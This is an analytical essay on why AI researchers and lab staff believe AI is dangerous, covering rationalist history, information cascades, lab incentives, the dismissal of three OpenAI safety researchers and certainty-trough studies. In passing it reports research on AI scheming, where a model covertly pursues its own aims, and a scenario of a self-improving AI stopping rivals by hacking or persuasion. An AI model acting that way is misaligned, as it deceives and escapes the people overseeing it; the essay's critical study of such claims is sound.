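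Prize competitions pay people who may never have joined a club or a forum. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered a prize for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI. An entry to the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* could also qualify if it informed a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, chosen by an outside company. This design was better than critics of the field might lead readers to expect, because work that informs an assumption can also undermine it. But the fund still decided which assumptions were worth a prize, and contestants had to learn its vocabulary to compete. Ahmed and colleagues argue that by the time the fund dissolved, after FTX went bankrupt, its grants had strengthened the community and the community's influence on how outsiders think about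 AI.

Ahmed has since become more critical. In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she argues that the community sustains itself by continually reproducing its own urgency, much of which she traces to American fear of China. The 2024 study supports her claim about how the community sustains itself better than her claim about China, because it describes channels through which members could renew one another's sense of urgency.

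### From Yudkowsky's writing to a job in the Bay Area

Cal Newport tells the history of the movement in an essay published by the New York Times on 5 September 2026. Ara republished it four days later as *Will AI lead us to extinction* (2026). In the mid-1990s the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky discovered the Extropians, futurists who expected technology to bring about a utopia. At first he shared their hope for superintelligent AI, but then he began to fear that nobody would be able to control it. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote a long series of posts on clear thinking, which he believed people would need to survive. His readers came to call themselves Rationalists.

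Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction about a boy who reasons scientifically. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit his writing with helping them decide to enter the field. A few established academics took the subject to a wider audience. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to research AI compatible with human interests. Most of their colleagues were unmoved. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently, and Saphra compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

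People worried about AI risk found little welcome in universities, which gave them good reason to stick together. Some Rationalists moved into shared houses around San Francisco, where they talked about AI safety and cognitive bias and, by Newport's account, experimented with polyamory and psychedelics. Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026) quotes a Harper's essay, *Child's Play*, which says that rationalism is, depending on whom you ask, a major intellectual movement, a nerdy subculture or "a small network of friend groups and polycules" (a polycule is a set of people linked by romantic relationships). By March 2024 the scene was distinctive enough for the New Yorker to run Andrew Marantz's *Among the AI Doomsayers*, which the Center for AI Safety lists on its website.

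Friendship and employment overlap in AI safety. Transformer suggests that almost any safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. It gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from the labs and from Coefficient. These ties are not improper, and academics also marry one another. But a researcher who concludes that the danger is exaggerated may have to say so to their friends, their partner and the people who pay them.

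In a June 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with frontier-lab researchers, some of them friends and others strangers. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades, almost all said they had no idea. Most of the people she knows in the industry, whatever their politics, expect AI to displace workers on a mass scale within a few years. Sun's sample is informal, and she gives no counts. One would expect such agreement across political lines if the belief spread through a workplace or a city, but equally if these people had all watched the same models improve.

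Sun found much less agreement about extinction. A few influential people told her that they didn't care whether humans stay in charge, or would even prefer that AIs took over, though she doesn't think this is common in the labs. She also found social pressure against worrying. "Doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for the sort of pessimist who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution, while founders win admiration by promising to automate all human labour. Sun thinks the label deters impressionable young people from choosing safety work, although technical safety research has some protection because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI. Whether a young engineer in San Francisco loses standing for dismissing the danger or for mentioning it may therefore depend on which parties they choose to attend.

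### Do the warnings contain any news?

Newport uses the history of rationalism to explain why the heads of AI companies talk as they do. He thinks these people are more eccentric than outsiders realise, and rejects the theory that their talk is all marketing. When Sam Altman of OpenAI calls his coming models "sobering", or Dario Amodei worries that AI will test humanity, Newport writes that this is "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I." and does not have to mean they have discovered frightening new evidence. In their circles, he says, people take it for granted that AI will advance quickly and transform everything, and regard anyone who talks differently as uninformed. He accepts that Altman and Amodei would probably not call themselves Rationalists today, but argues that their ties to the movement made a radical idea seem normal.

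Newport's essay appeared three days before Coxon resigned, so it was about chief executives, not the staff who spoke out that week. He has a good deal of evidence that the executives' companies were connected to the movement. DeepMind got its first big investment from Peter Thiel, whom two of its founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, had met through an introduction from Yudkowsky. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts. Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI did not take alignment seriously enough.

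The introduction to an investor shows that Hassabis and Legg knew Yudkowsky, but they may have had their own reasons for expecting powerful AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, which suggests that the same writing made some readers afraid and others ambitious. The core idea is also older than the movement. In a follow-up post, Newport himself traces talk of self-improving machines to the 1960s and links to a paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a similar point about popular culture. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, so an engineer could have picked up the fear from films.

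Newport also asks what would have happened if companies without links to rationalism had built generative AI. He points to China, where he says people treat AI as a lower-risk technology to share and sell, and to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has little connection to the movement and considers science-fiction scenarios useless. This is the right kind of comparison, but both cases differ from Anthropic in other ways. Huang's company would lose chip sales in a slowdown. After weeks of interviews in China, Sun described the mood there as pragmatism about a technology that people consider inevitable. That pragmatism could exist alongside serious private worry.

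The blogger Zappable, in *Why are AI Researchers Concerned About AI Risk?*, objects that Newport dismisses catastrophic risk and implies that readers can ignore those who warn of it as some kind of weird Rationalists. This objection does not refute Newport's narrower claim. If Amodei would have sounded just as worried whatever his company had found this year, the public can learn little about those findings from his worry. But that does not justify dismissing the risk. A person can repeat an argument for 20 years and be right each time, so critics still have to answer it. Newport offers technical reasons elsewhere for doubting that language models can become superintelligent, and their strength does not depend on anything Yudkowsky wrote.

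Several of the best-known people worried about AI risk came from outside the movement. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, spent their careers on neural networks in mainstream research. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, which chatbots such as ChatGPT had prompted (AP, in Fortune, 2023). By then he had also signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Matuschak reports Bengio saying that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, but that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind. Matuschak also quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called the prospect terrifying and said he thought about it practically all the time.

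This is a problem for the purely cultural theory. Hinton and Bengio became worried without living in a Berkeley group house, and Bengio dates his change of mind to a change in the technology, as common exposure would predict. The movement may still have influenced them. By 2023 its arguments had circulated for well over a decade, and its organisations gave outsiders a way to express concern. Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Logic's *Doom Inc* reports that the Center shared a significant donor, Open Philanthropy, with the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk. Because a donor can help people publish a worry they already have, the shared funding is better evidence of how the warning gained publicity than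 of why Bengio believed it.

### When agreement is worth less than it looks

One purpose of the Center's statement was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the danger seriously. The list of names shows a hesitant researcher that respected people are worried, but the single-sentence statement doesn't explain why. If enough people sign because of the names already there, the list can grow long without much evidence behind it, which economists call an information cascade.

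Suppose the staff of a lab must say, one after another, whether a new model is dangerous. At the outset, the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each person spends an hour alone with it and forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Everyone hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

The first two people both say "dangerous", but the third spends an hour that leaves her reassured. Each of the two verdicts multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.3, and her own impression divides them by the same amount. Her impression therefore cancels one verdict and leaves the odds at 7 to 3, a 70% chance of danger, so she should say "dangerous" despite her own evidence. The fourth person learns nothing from her verdict, since she would have given it whatever she had seen, and faces the same calculation. The same is true of everyone after that, so all forty people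 say "dangerous" on the basis of the first two people's impressions.

The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They disagree the other 42% of the time. If undecided people follow their own signal, these two verdicts cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. A cascade begins as soon as a pair agrees, which happens within the first four people 82% of the time. About 15.5% of cascades settle on the wrong answer, which is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09).

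The group does better than one person deciding alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time, but much worse than it could. If 21 people wrote down their impressions before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong only about 2.6% of the time. Everyone in the cascade behaves sensibly, but the group still makes no use of most of what its members know. The arithmetic is the same if the first two people say "safe", so a department of academics can convince itself in the same way that there is little to worry about.

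Researchers can escape a cascade by giving reasons for their beliefs. A long LessWrong post that sets out an argument lets readers judge the evidence, and Transformer credits the forum with detailed, good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues. A p(doom) exchanged over dinner without reasons is much closer to the cascade model. When McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, he asked them to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others, a habit that would stop a cascade if people kept to it. Apparently they don't always, since "not enough independent thought" was among the field's mistakes that the interviewees named most often.

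Opinions can also overlap when nobody copies anybody, because people have read the same books or tested the same models. Suppose 20 colleagues each estimate a risk. They are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. The average of *n* such estimates is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

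n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With *n* = 20 and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, so the 20 colleagues provide about as much evidence as two independent judges. Adding more colleagues hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. Three equally accurate strangers with unrelated errors would provide more evidence than a thousand such colleagues. If the correlation were only 0.1, the 20 colleagues would be equivalent to almost seven independent judges.

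The formula concerns shared errors, not shared opinions. Twenty people who read an accurate thermometer will agree and all be right. If the thermometer is faulty, asking a twenty-first person to read it won't reveal the fault.

The 70% and the 0.5 in these models are illustrative, not measurements of AI safety researchers or their critics. McLean's interviews give only a rough idea of how uniform the field is. He found it more divided than outsiders might suppose. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models and four did not, while seven broadly accepted the standard story of an AI takeover and two explicitly rejected it. But everybody he asked already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The researchers' errors may therefore be fairly independent on how a catastrophe would happen but closely correlated on whether one is plausible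 at all.

### What insularity gained the field and what it cost

The field gained speed by building its own institutions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Knowing people personally also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said he has to vet a stranger from the internet but can just message someone he knows. The community also kept working on the subject for years when most universities avoided it and public funders had little interest in it. If the danger is real, that early work may prove extremely valuable, and a more conventional group of researchers would probably not have done it.

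The drawback is that few outsiders check the results. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but even so, the statistical upper limit on the share of papers citing such a check is about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly, so the researchers seem willing to admit that they could be wrong, but they have few arrangements for finding out whether they are.

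A team quoted in Transformer sees this problem in research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims. The team compares this research to attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. It says most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that already expected dangerous AI soon. The team wants better evidence because it takes the risk seriously.

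Isolation has also wasted effort. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established conferences and then rediscover existing methods. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in academic venues, they usually said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write academic papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the worrying one, because researchers who only want to talk to colleagues will rarely hear an objection that those colleagues have all missed. Krueger also warned LessWrong's users that some established academics see them as beginners with more confidence than knowledge. A reader of Transformer added that people who mostly talk to one another never learn to explain themselves to the public.

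Social reasons can also make sceptics slow to change their minds. The commenter who brought up *The Terminator* also mentions not wanting to take "the ego hit" of admitting they had been wrong about AI safety for so long. Academic caution can hide the same reluctance. Peer review in machine learning is also working poorly, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT.

Still, some insiders defend slow institutions. Ajeya Cotra, a longtime researcher on AI risk, compares them to courts, whose conservative rules of evidence sometimes lead to the wrong verdict. She thinks abolishing those rules would be more likely to help the state punish people it finds inconvenient than to make justice swift and reliable. She also thinks scientists may take less time to agree about AI than they did about tobacco or climate change, because the technology's rapid improvement could push them toward consensus.

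## What does working inside an AI company add?

In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". None of the surveys so far can check this claim about lab employees. One might expect senior people to be less concerned, since they have the most money and reputation invested in the work. If Marks is right, either a career at a lab makes people more concerned or concerned people are more likely to reach senior positions.

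According to Responsible AI UK, the UCL survey found no difference in this fear between industry and universities. Any workplace effect therefore probably comes from some or all of the frontier labs.

Marks gave no figures, and as a safety researcher he probably knows the senior people who care about safety better than those who run sales or data centres. The nearest thing to a count is the share of staff who signed the July letter asking for tools to pace AI development. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* repeats a tally made soon after the letter's release, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. It found that 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab (199 of 10,219). The rate was much higher among the best-known people. Anthropic's chief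 executive and four other co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. This fits what Marks said, but the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, and the letter did not mention extinction.

### Why senior staff might worry more

Selection alone could produce the pattern. Imagine a lab founded by 50 people, 40 of whom fear extinction. It hires 950 more, one in five of whom share that fear. Years later, the founders hold 50 of the 100 senior jobs, and recruits promoted without regard to their opinions hold the other 50. Although nobody has changed their mind, half the senior staff are now afraid (40 founders and 10 recruits), compared with a fifth of everyone else.

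Some founders fit this story. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, and so before it had staff who could have persuaded him, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The quotation appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

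Influence could widen the gap. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who thinks the fear of extinction is unrealistic, describes one way this could happen in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He has seen people start with mild statements about danger, receive attention or praise, and grow more alarmist. He says they then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. Senior people have had the most time for this to happen and have the most public statements to stay consistent with.

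But years of working inside an AI company can also make people less afraid. Yudkowsky and Soares think lab staff have grown used to odds that would horrify other engineers. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and even the lower figure is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit. He added that this leaves a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. If long experience makes some people more anxious and others calmer, simply comparing senior and junior staff will show only the net effect.

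The explanation most flattering to the labs is that their staff have better information. Senior staff see unreleased models, incident reports and the results of failed safety work. An August 2026 Anthropic survey gives this some indirect support. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions. On average, employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US adults with jobs expected 28%. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

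The two groups therefore seem to reason alike from different starting points, and experience with AI may explain part of that difference. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic's staff said AI cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But much of Anthropic's work is programming, which suits AI unusually well, and people who find AI useful are more likely to apply there. Even if the two groups reason alike about jobs, they may not do so about extinction, where they have far less experience to draw on.

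Senior people may also talk more openly about their fears. A chief scientist can say that the company's product might kill everyone without being fired, but a recruit on probation may not want to take that risk. Marks would then hear more fear from senior people even if junior people were just as afraid.

### Hiring, founding stories and office talk

The clearest evidence of hiring for mission comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes the careers that brought them there. Tomek Korbak had worked on training methods for language models during his doctorate and then at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI security institute. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, the safety nonprofit. They write that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives".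 For people like these, concern about AI came before the job. But they are specialists, and the three companies in the July tally have more than 26,000 employees in total. A lawyer or a chip engineer who joined for the salary was not selected in the same way.

Hiring may also explain why Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at three times the rate of OpenAI's, though Anthropic's chief executive had also signed it, so employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. Employees do not always share a founder's worry about AI, or at least do not always voice it. Elon Musk once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, yet thezvi found staff of his company xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing from the signatories.

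Recruits learn what a company is for from its founding story. A newcomer can conclude from the Anthropic founders' break with OpenAI over alignment that the danger is real and that the company must keep up with less careful rivals. The second belief can come to outweigh the first. Coxon told Mills that there is sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

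Yudkowsky and Soares are harsher about such stories. They say that engineers now explain their work by saying that China would otherwise build advanced AI first, although nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. From this they guess that the explanation came after the decision. That may be unfair, because a company can acquire a good reason for racing when a serious rival appears.

What leaders say every day probably matters more than the company's founding story. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies two ideas from other industries to AI developers. The "tone at the top" is what senior leaders communicate about risk and safety. In a speak-up culture, employees can raise concerns without fearing the consequences. The employees who first notice a hazard usually work several levels below those who decide how to respond, so if these employees keep quiet, leaders can underestimate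 the danger for years.

Most companies' published safety plans pay little attention to risk culture. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 8 of 12 developers at 10% or lower on it. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, on building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work. Its plan includes regular safety drills and interviews in which engineering teams describe early warning signs. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, is among the best-known sceptics of science-fiction scenarios, so a company can evidently plan to train engineers to look for hazards without teaching them to expect the end of the world. These scores rate documents, though, and engineers at a lab with a thin document may still discuss risk frankly and at length.

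### Promotion and shares

A lab might promote people who worry about AI risk because it needs them to run safety teams, or hold them back because they delay releases. The names on the July letter show that some worried people have reached top positions, but not how many others the company passed over, or whether the successful ones became worried before or after their promotion. It is hard to say more without personnel records.

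The incentive from shares is easier to see. An employee who holds them has a reason to stay, to avoid damaging the company in public, and to decide that the danger is tolerable. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their stock vests. Anthropic plans to list its shares, and Nolan reported in September that OpenAI was preparing to do the same and hoped to be valued at more than $1 trillion. The same pressure exists well beyond the labs. About 40% of the US stock market is now tied to the story of AI's success, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

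Senior staff generally hold the most shares. If they are also the most afraid, as Marks says, the money has not stopped them from believing in the danger, though it may still affect what they do about it. Critics of the industry counter that the fear itself is good for the share price.

### Does alarm pay?

Ng makes the familiar charges that warnings attract investors and lead to regulation that burdens competitors, including those who release their models for anyone to download. He adds that warnings let a company present itself as the safe choice, and that someone could build a business helping others comply with the new rules. He does not claim to know which of these motives any particular person has, and says he would rather argue about policies on their merits. He also says he strongly supports open-source software, which some of those policies would burden.

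In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us can't understand, and succeeded so well that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this account, engineers' fear is sincere but also flattering, because it implies that they are important enough to end the world. Evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon's lost shares, therefore doesn't count against Ball's theory. The theory's weakness is that an engineer who has absorbed a company myth may sound the same as one who has carefully weighed the evidence.

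OpenAI and Anthropic did not invent the belief, however. Even the term p(doom) dates from around 2010, according to Goedecke. The companies could still have amplified the belief. Yudkowsky and Soares, who themselves think AI is a world-ending issue and want everyone to stop building superintelligence, nonetheless suspect that in 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by telling sincerely worried donors that it was one.

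Voicing alarm has also become bad for the companies' business. According to Axios, the labs were already panicking about public dislike of AI and data centres before Anthropic's insiders spoke out in September. Newport, a critic of the companies, thinks they are acting against their commercial interest. He estimates that giving up the unsupervised hacking agents he objects to would have almost no effect on their projected revenue. He may be too optimistic, since a company that gives up long unsupervised runs may find it harder to sell agents for long jobs.

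Altman's public statements have changed too much to reflect either a steady marketing campaign or a steady fear. In 2023 he urged US senators to license AI developers. By 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), he had become more optimistic in tone and was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen counted him among the OpenAI leaders who said AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have adjusted his statements as the political risks to his company changed. Either way, a chief executive's tone is a poor guide to how worried the staff are.

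The theory that warnings about AI are marketing explains why companies let them circulate better than it explains why engineers believe them. A frightening reputation may bring a company customers, investors or friendly regulation, but an engineer who privately expects a catastrophe gains none of these from the belief, which also makes a comfortable salary harder to enjoy.

### How people stay in a job they fear

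Marks says he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to lower the chance of extinction. Safety researchers can give that reason, but most lab employees make models more capable or help to sell them.

For those employees, the main argument is that a careful developer should build advanced AI first. Goedecke describes the version that makes the race look most urgent, in which an AI that can improve itself will pull ahead so quickly that no rival can catch up, and may then stop every other project by hacking or persuasion. If so, only one company can win, and an engineer who trusts their own company more than its competitors should want it to win and would be wrong to let those competitors develop the technology unopposed.

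The argument for a careful company joining the race depends on how much the race itself adds to the danger. Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence with a 30% risk of catastrophe and a careful one with a 10% risk. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 20%. But competition makes both companies hurry. If hurrying adds ten percentage points to each company's risk, they become 40% and 20%, and the average returns to 30%, so joining has not reduced the risk, and if hurrying adds more than that, joining has increased it.

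Nobody has measured the real figures. Coxon thinks that companies under pressure to race will have to cut corners. Marks says that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would misuse the technology or build it less safely. Many people who accept this argument for racing would rather not have to race. Marks reports that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder. If everyone had to slow down, such people could do so without falling behind less responsible rivals. That may be why so many could, without resigning, sign a letter asking the government to prepare for a general slowdown.

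Another argument, made by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is that more powerful models will be needed to make later models safe. He has also called the race towards self-improving AI risky and supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Nolan reports that OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, about a week before Pachocki published these views. An outsider may find this hypocritical, but someone who believes the new model will help make later ones safe would not.

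Others seem to have given up on influencing the outcome. Musk said he came to see that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and preferred to take part. A few influential people do not think a machine takeover would be a disaster. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Low concern in a company can therefore mean either that people doubt machines will take over or that the prospect does not much bother them.

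Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many staff only half believe what they say. A person can accept an argument for extinction without ever picturing their own friends dead. The essay on the If Anyone Builds It site calls this a "missing mood", economist Bryan Caplan's phrase, because the speakers show no grief or horror. The suspicion is plausible for someone who jokes while quoting a p(doom). But people show their feelings differently, so calm is weak evidence of doubt. When a dying patient's colleagues are calm, for example, they usually still believe the diagnosis.

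### Secrecy and departures

Lab employees can't publish much of what frightens or reassures them. This protects trade secrets and sometimes the public, but it also means that staff discuss the most important evidence almost entirely with colleagues. Outsiders can't correct overreaction to an unreleased model or complacency about it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic demanded a "right to warn" the public (Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

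People who disagree with their colleagues can leave, which changes the average opinion of those who remain. When a worried researcher resigns from a lab, the remaining staff are slightly less worried on average. Sceptics may leave too, but a post saying that a former employer worries too much would be unlikely to spread as far as Coxon's, so the departures that reach the newspapers are a biased sample. Not all of these departures are about extinction. In February 2026, Global News reported that Hitzig, at OpenAI, feared the company was weakening its principles to keep users engaged, and that Mrinank Sharma, at Anthropic, worried about AI's capacity to "distort humanity".

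### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni became public on 1 October 2026, and a week later the three published their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had brought in the outside evaluator METR for that investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

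OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons. In a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

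Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He believes the company dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

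Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had the access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. Korbak and colleagues write that she once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny being the source of a leaked story about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

Wang's case gives some support to OpenAI's statement that the matter went beyond METR, but it does not show that dismissal was a normal penalty. Judging that would require knowing how the company treats similar lapses by employees who do not work on safety, and OpenAI has not released this information. The company says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations, which include keeping outside auditors and preserving the ability to monitor models. An internal memo it gave to NPR reads, "We do not terminate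 employees for raising concerns."

Whoever is right, the affair makes it harder to infer private beliefs from public statements. The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, silence at OpenAI no longer suggests contentment. Most of the warnings that staff did make in public were safe to make because company leaders agreed with them. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter, but the company's chief scientist also signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it. At Anthropic, where the leaders are openly worried, the employees with a reason to keep quiet may be those who think the risk is overblown.

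### Following staff over time

Marks's claim about seniority, Coxon's contrast between the two companies and the account of fear among OpenAI's remaining staff all rest only on testimony. The witnesses were well placed to know, but each was also involved in the argument. Asking employees the same questions every year, starting when they apply for the job, could replace much of this testimony with more systematic evidence.

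| Possible reason senior staff seem more worried | What the study would find |
|---|---|
| Selection | They were already more worried when they applied, and changed little afterwards |
| Influence | New recruits move towards the opinions of their own team, even when all teams see the same results |
| Better information | Opinions change after people gain access to new results, whichever team they belong to |
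| Freedom to speak | Junior and senior staff give similar answers anonymously and different ones under their own names |

More than one row could be true. The researchers would need to record each person's job, access to unreleased models and shareholding. They could also compare answers shortly before and after shares vest. An outside body should run the study, because employees may not trust an employer's promise of anonymity after October. Getting enough answers looks feasible, since more than 1,300 people replied to Anthropic's own survey. xAI says in its safety framework that it may survey employees for their views on important future developments in AI.

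The study would also have to keep questioning people after they leave. Otherwise, if a lab's most frightened employees all resigned, its staff would appear to have become less frightened even if nobody had changed their mind.

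## Are the people closest to a risky technology usually the most worried?

If Marks is right that senior staff at AI companies worry most, those companies differ from some of the best-studied organisations that have built dangerous technology. Before the current AI boom, sociologists and anthropologists spent years with missile engineers, bomb designers, rocket engineers and climate modellers. They found that people who worked closely with a technology often knew about faults that outsiders didn't, but over time could also come to see those faults as ordinary.

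### Makers, users and opponents of nuclear missiles

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how Americans came to believe that their nuclear missiles were accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of a circle within which half the warheads should land, which nobody could check under real conditions. Crews fired test missiles from California towards the Marshall Islands, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic. The tests showed how tightly the warheads clustered. Critics argued that differences in gravity along an untried route might push the whole cluster off target.

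MacKenzie drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials, and found that confidence in the figures varied with a person's position. The makers, who built guidance systems and analysed the tests, knew how many judgement calls lay behind each number and had real doubts. The committed users, who belonged to the missile programme and relied on its figures without producing them, had the fewest doubts because they saw the final number without the arguments behind it and had plans that depended on it. The opponents, who distrusted the programme or wanted a different weapon, had strong doubts. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, preferred bombers and made the missiles' unreliability a campaign issue.

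A graph of doubt against distance from the work therefore starts high, dips in the middle and rises again. MacKenzie named the dip the certainty trough. MacKenzie (1998) returned to the idea in *The Certainty Trough*, contrasting it with the common assumption that the people who know a technology best trust it most, while the ignorant fear it.

One weakness of the graph is that its horizontal axis mixes knowledge with politics, as a reading group pointed out in the blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007). Goldwater was further from the guidance laboratories than an engineer, but he doubted the missiles largely because of what he wanted the country to buy. An opponent may also know a great deal. The trough is safest to use for comparing makers with committed users, who are on the same side and differ mainly in how they got their information.

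### "Distance lends enchantment"

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent more than three decades following the physicists searching for gravitational waves, describes a similar pattern with the phrase "distance lends enchantment". He means that outsiders are too sure about science. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explains that research seen from far away looks either decisively right or decisively wrong.

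Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, explain why scientists in neighbouring fields are usually the first to become certain about a scientific dispute. A dispute typically has a core of perhaps a dozen scientists whose own experiments or theories bear on it. They are slow to become certain because they keep hearing one another's objections. Scientists in neighbouring fields hear about the dispute through journals, colleagues and the press, all of which simplify it. Having to make decisions also increases certainty. A funder must either pay for cold-fusion research or refuse, and the remaining doubts are harder to maintain once the money is allocated.

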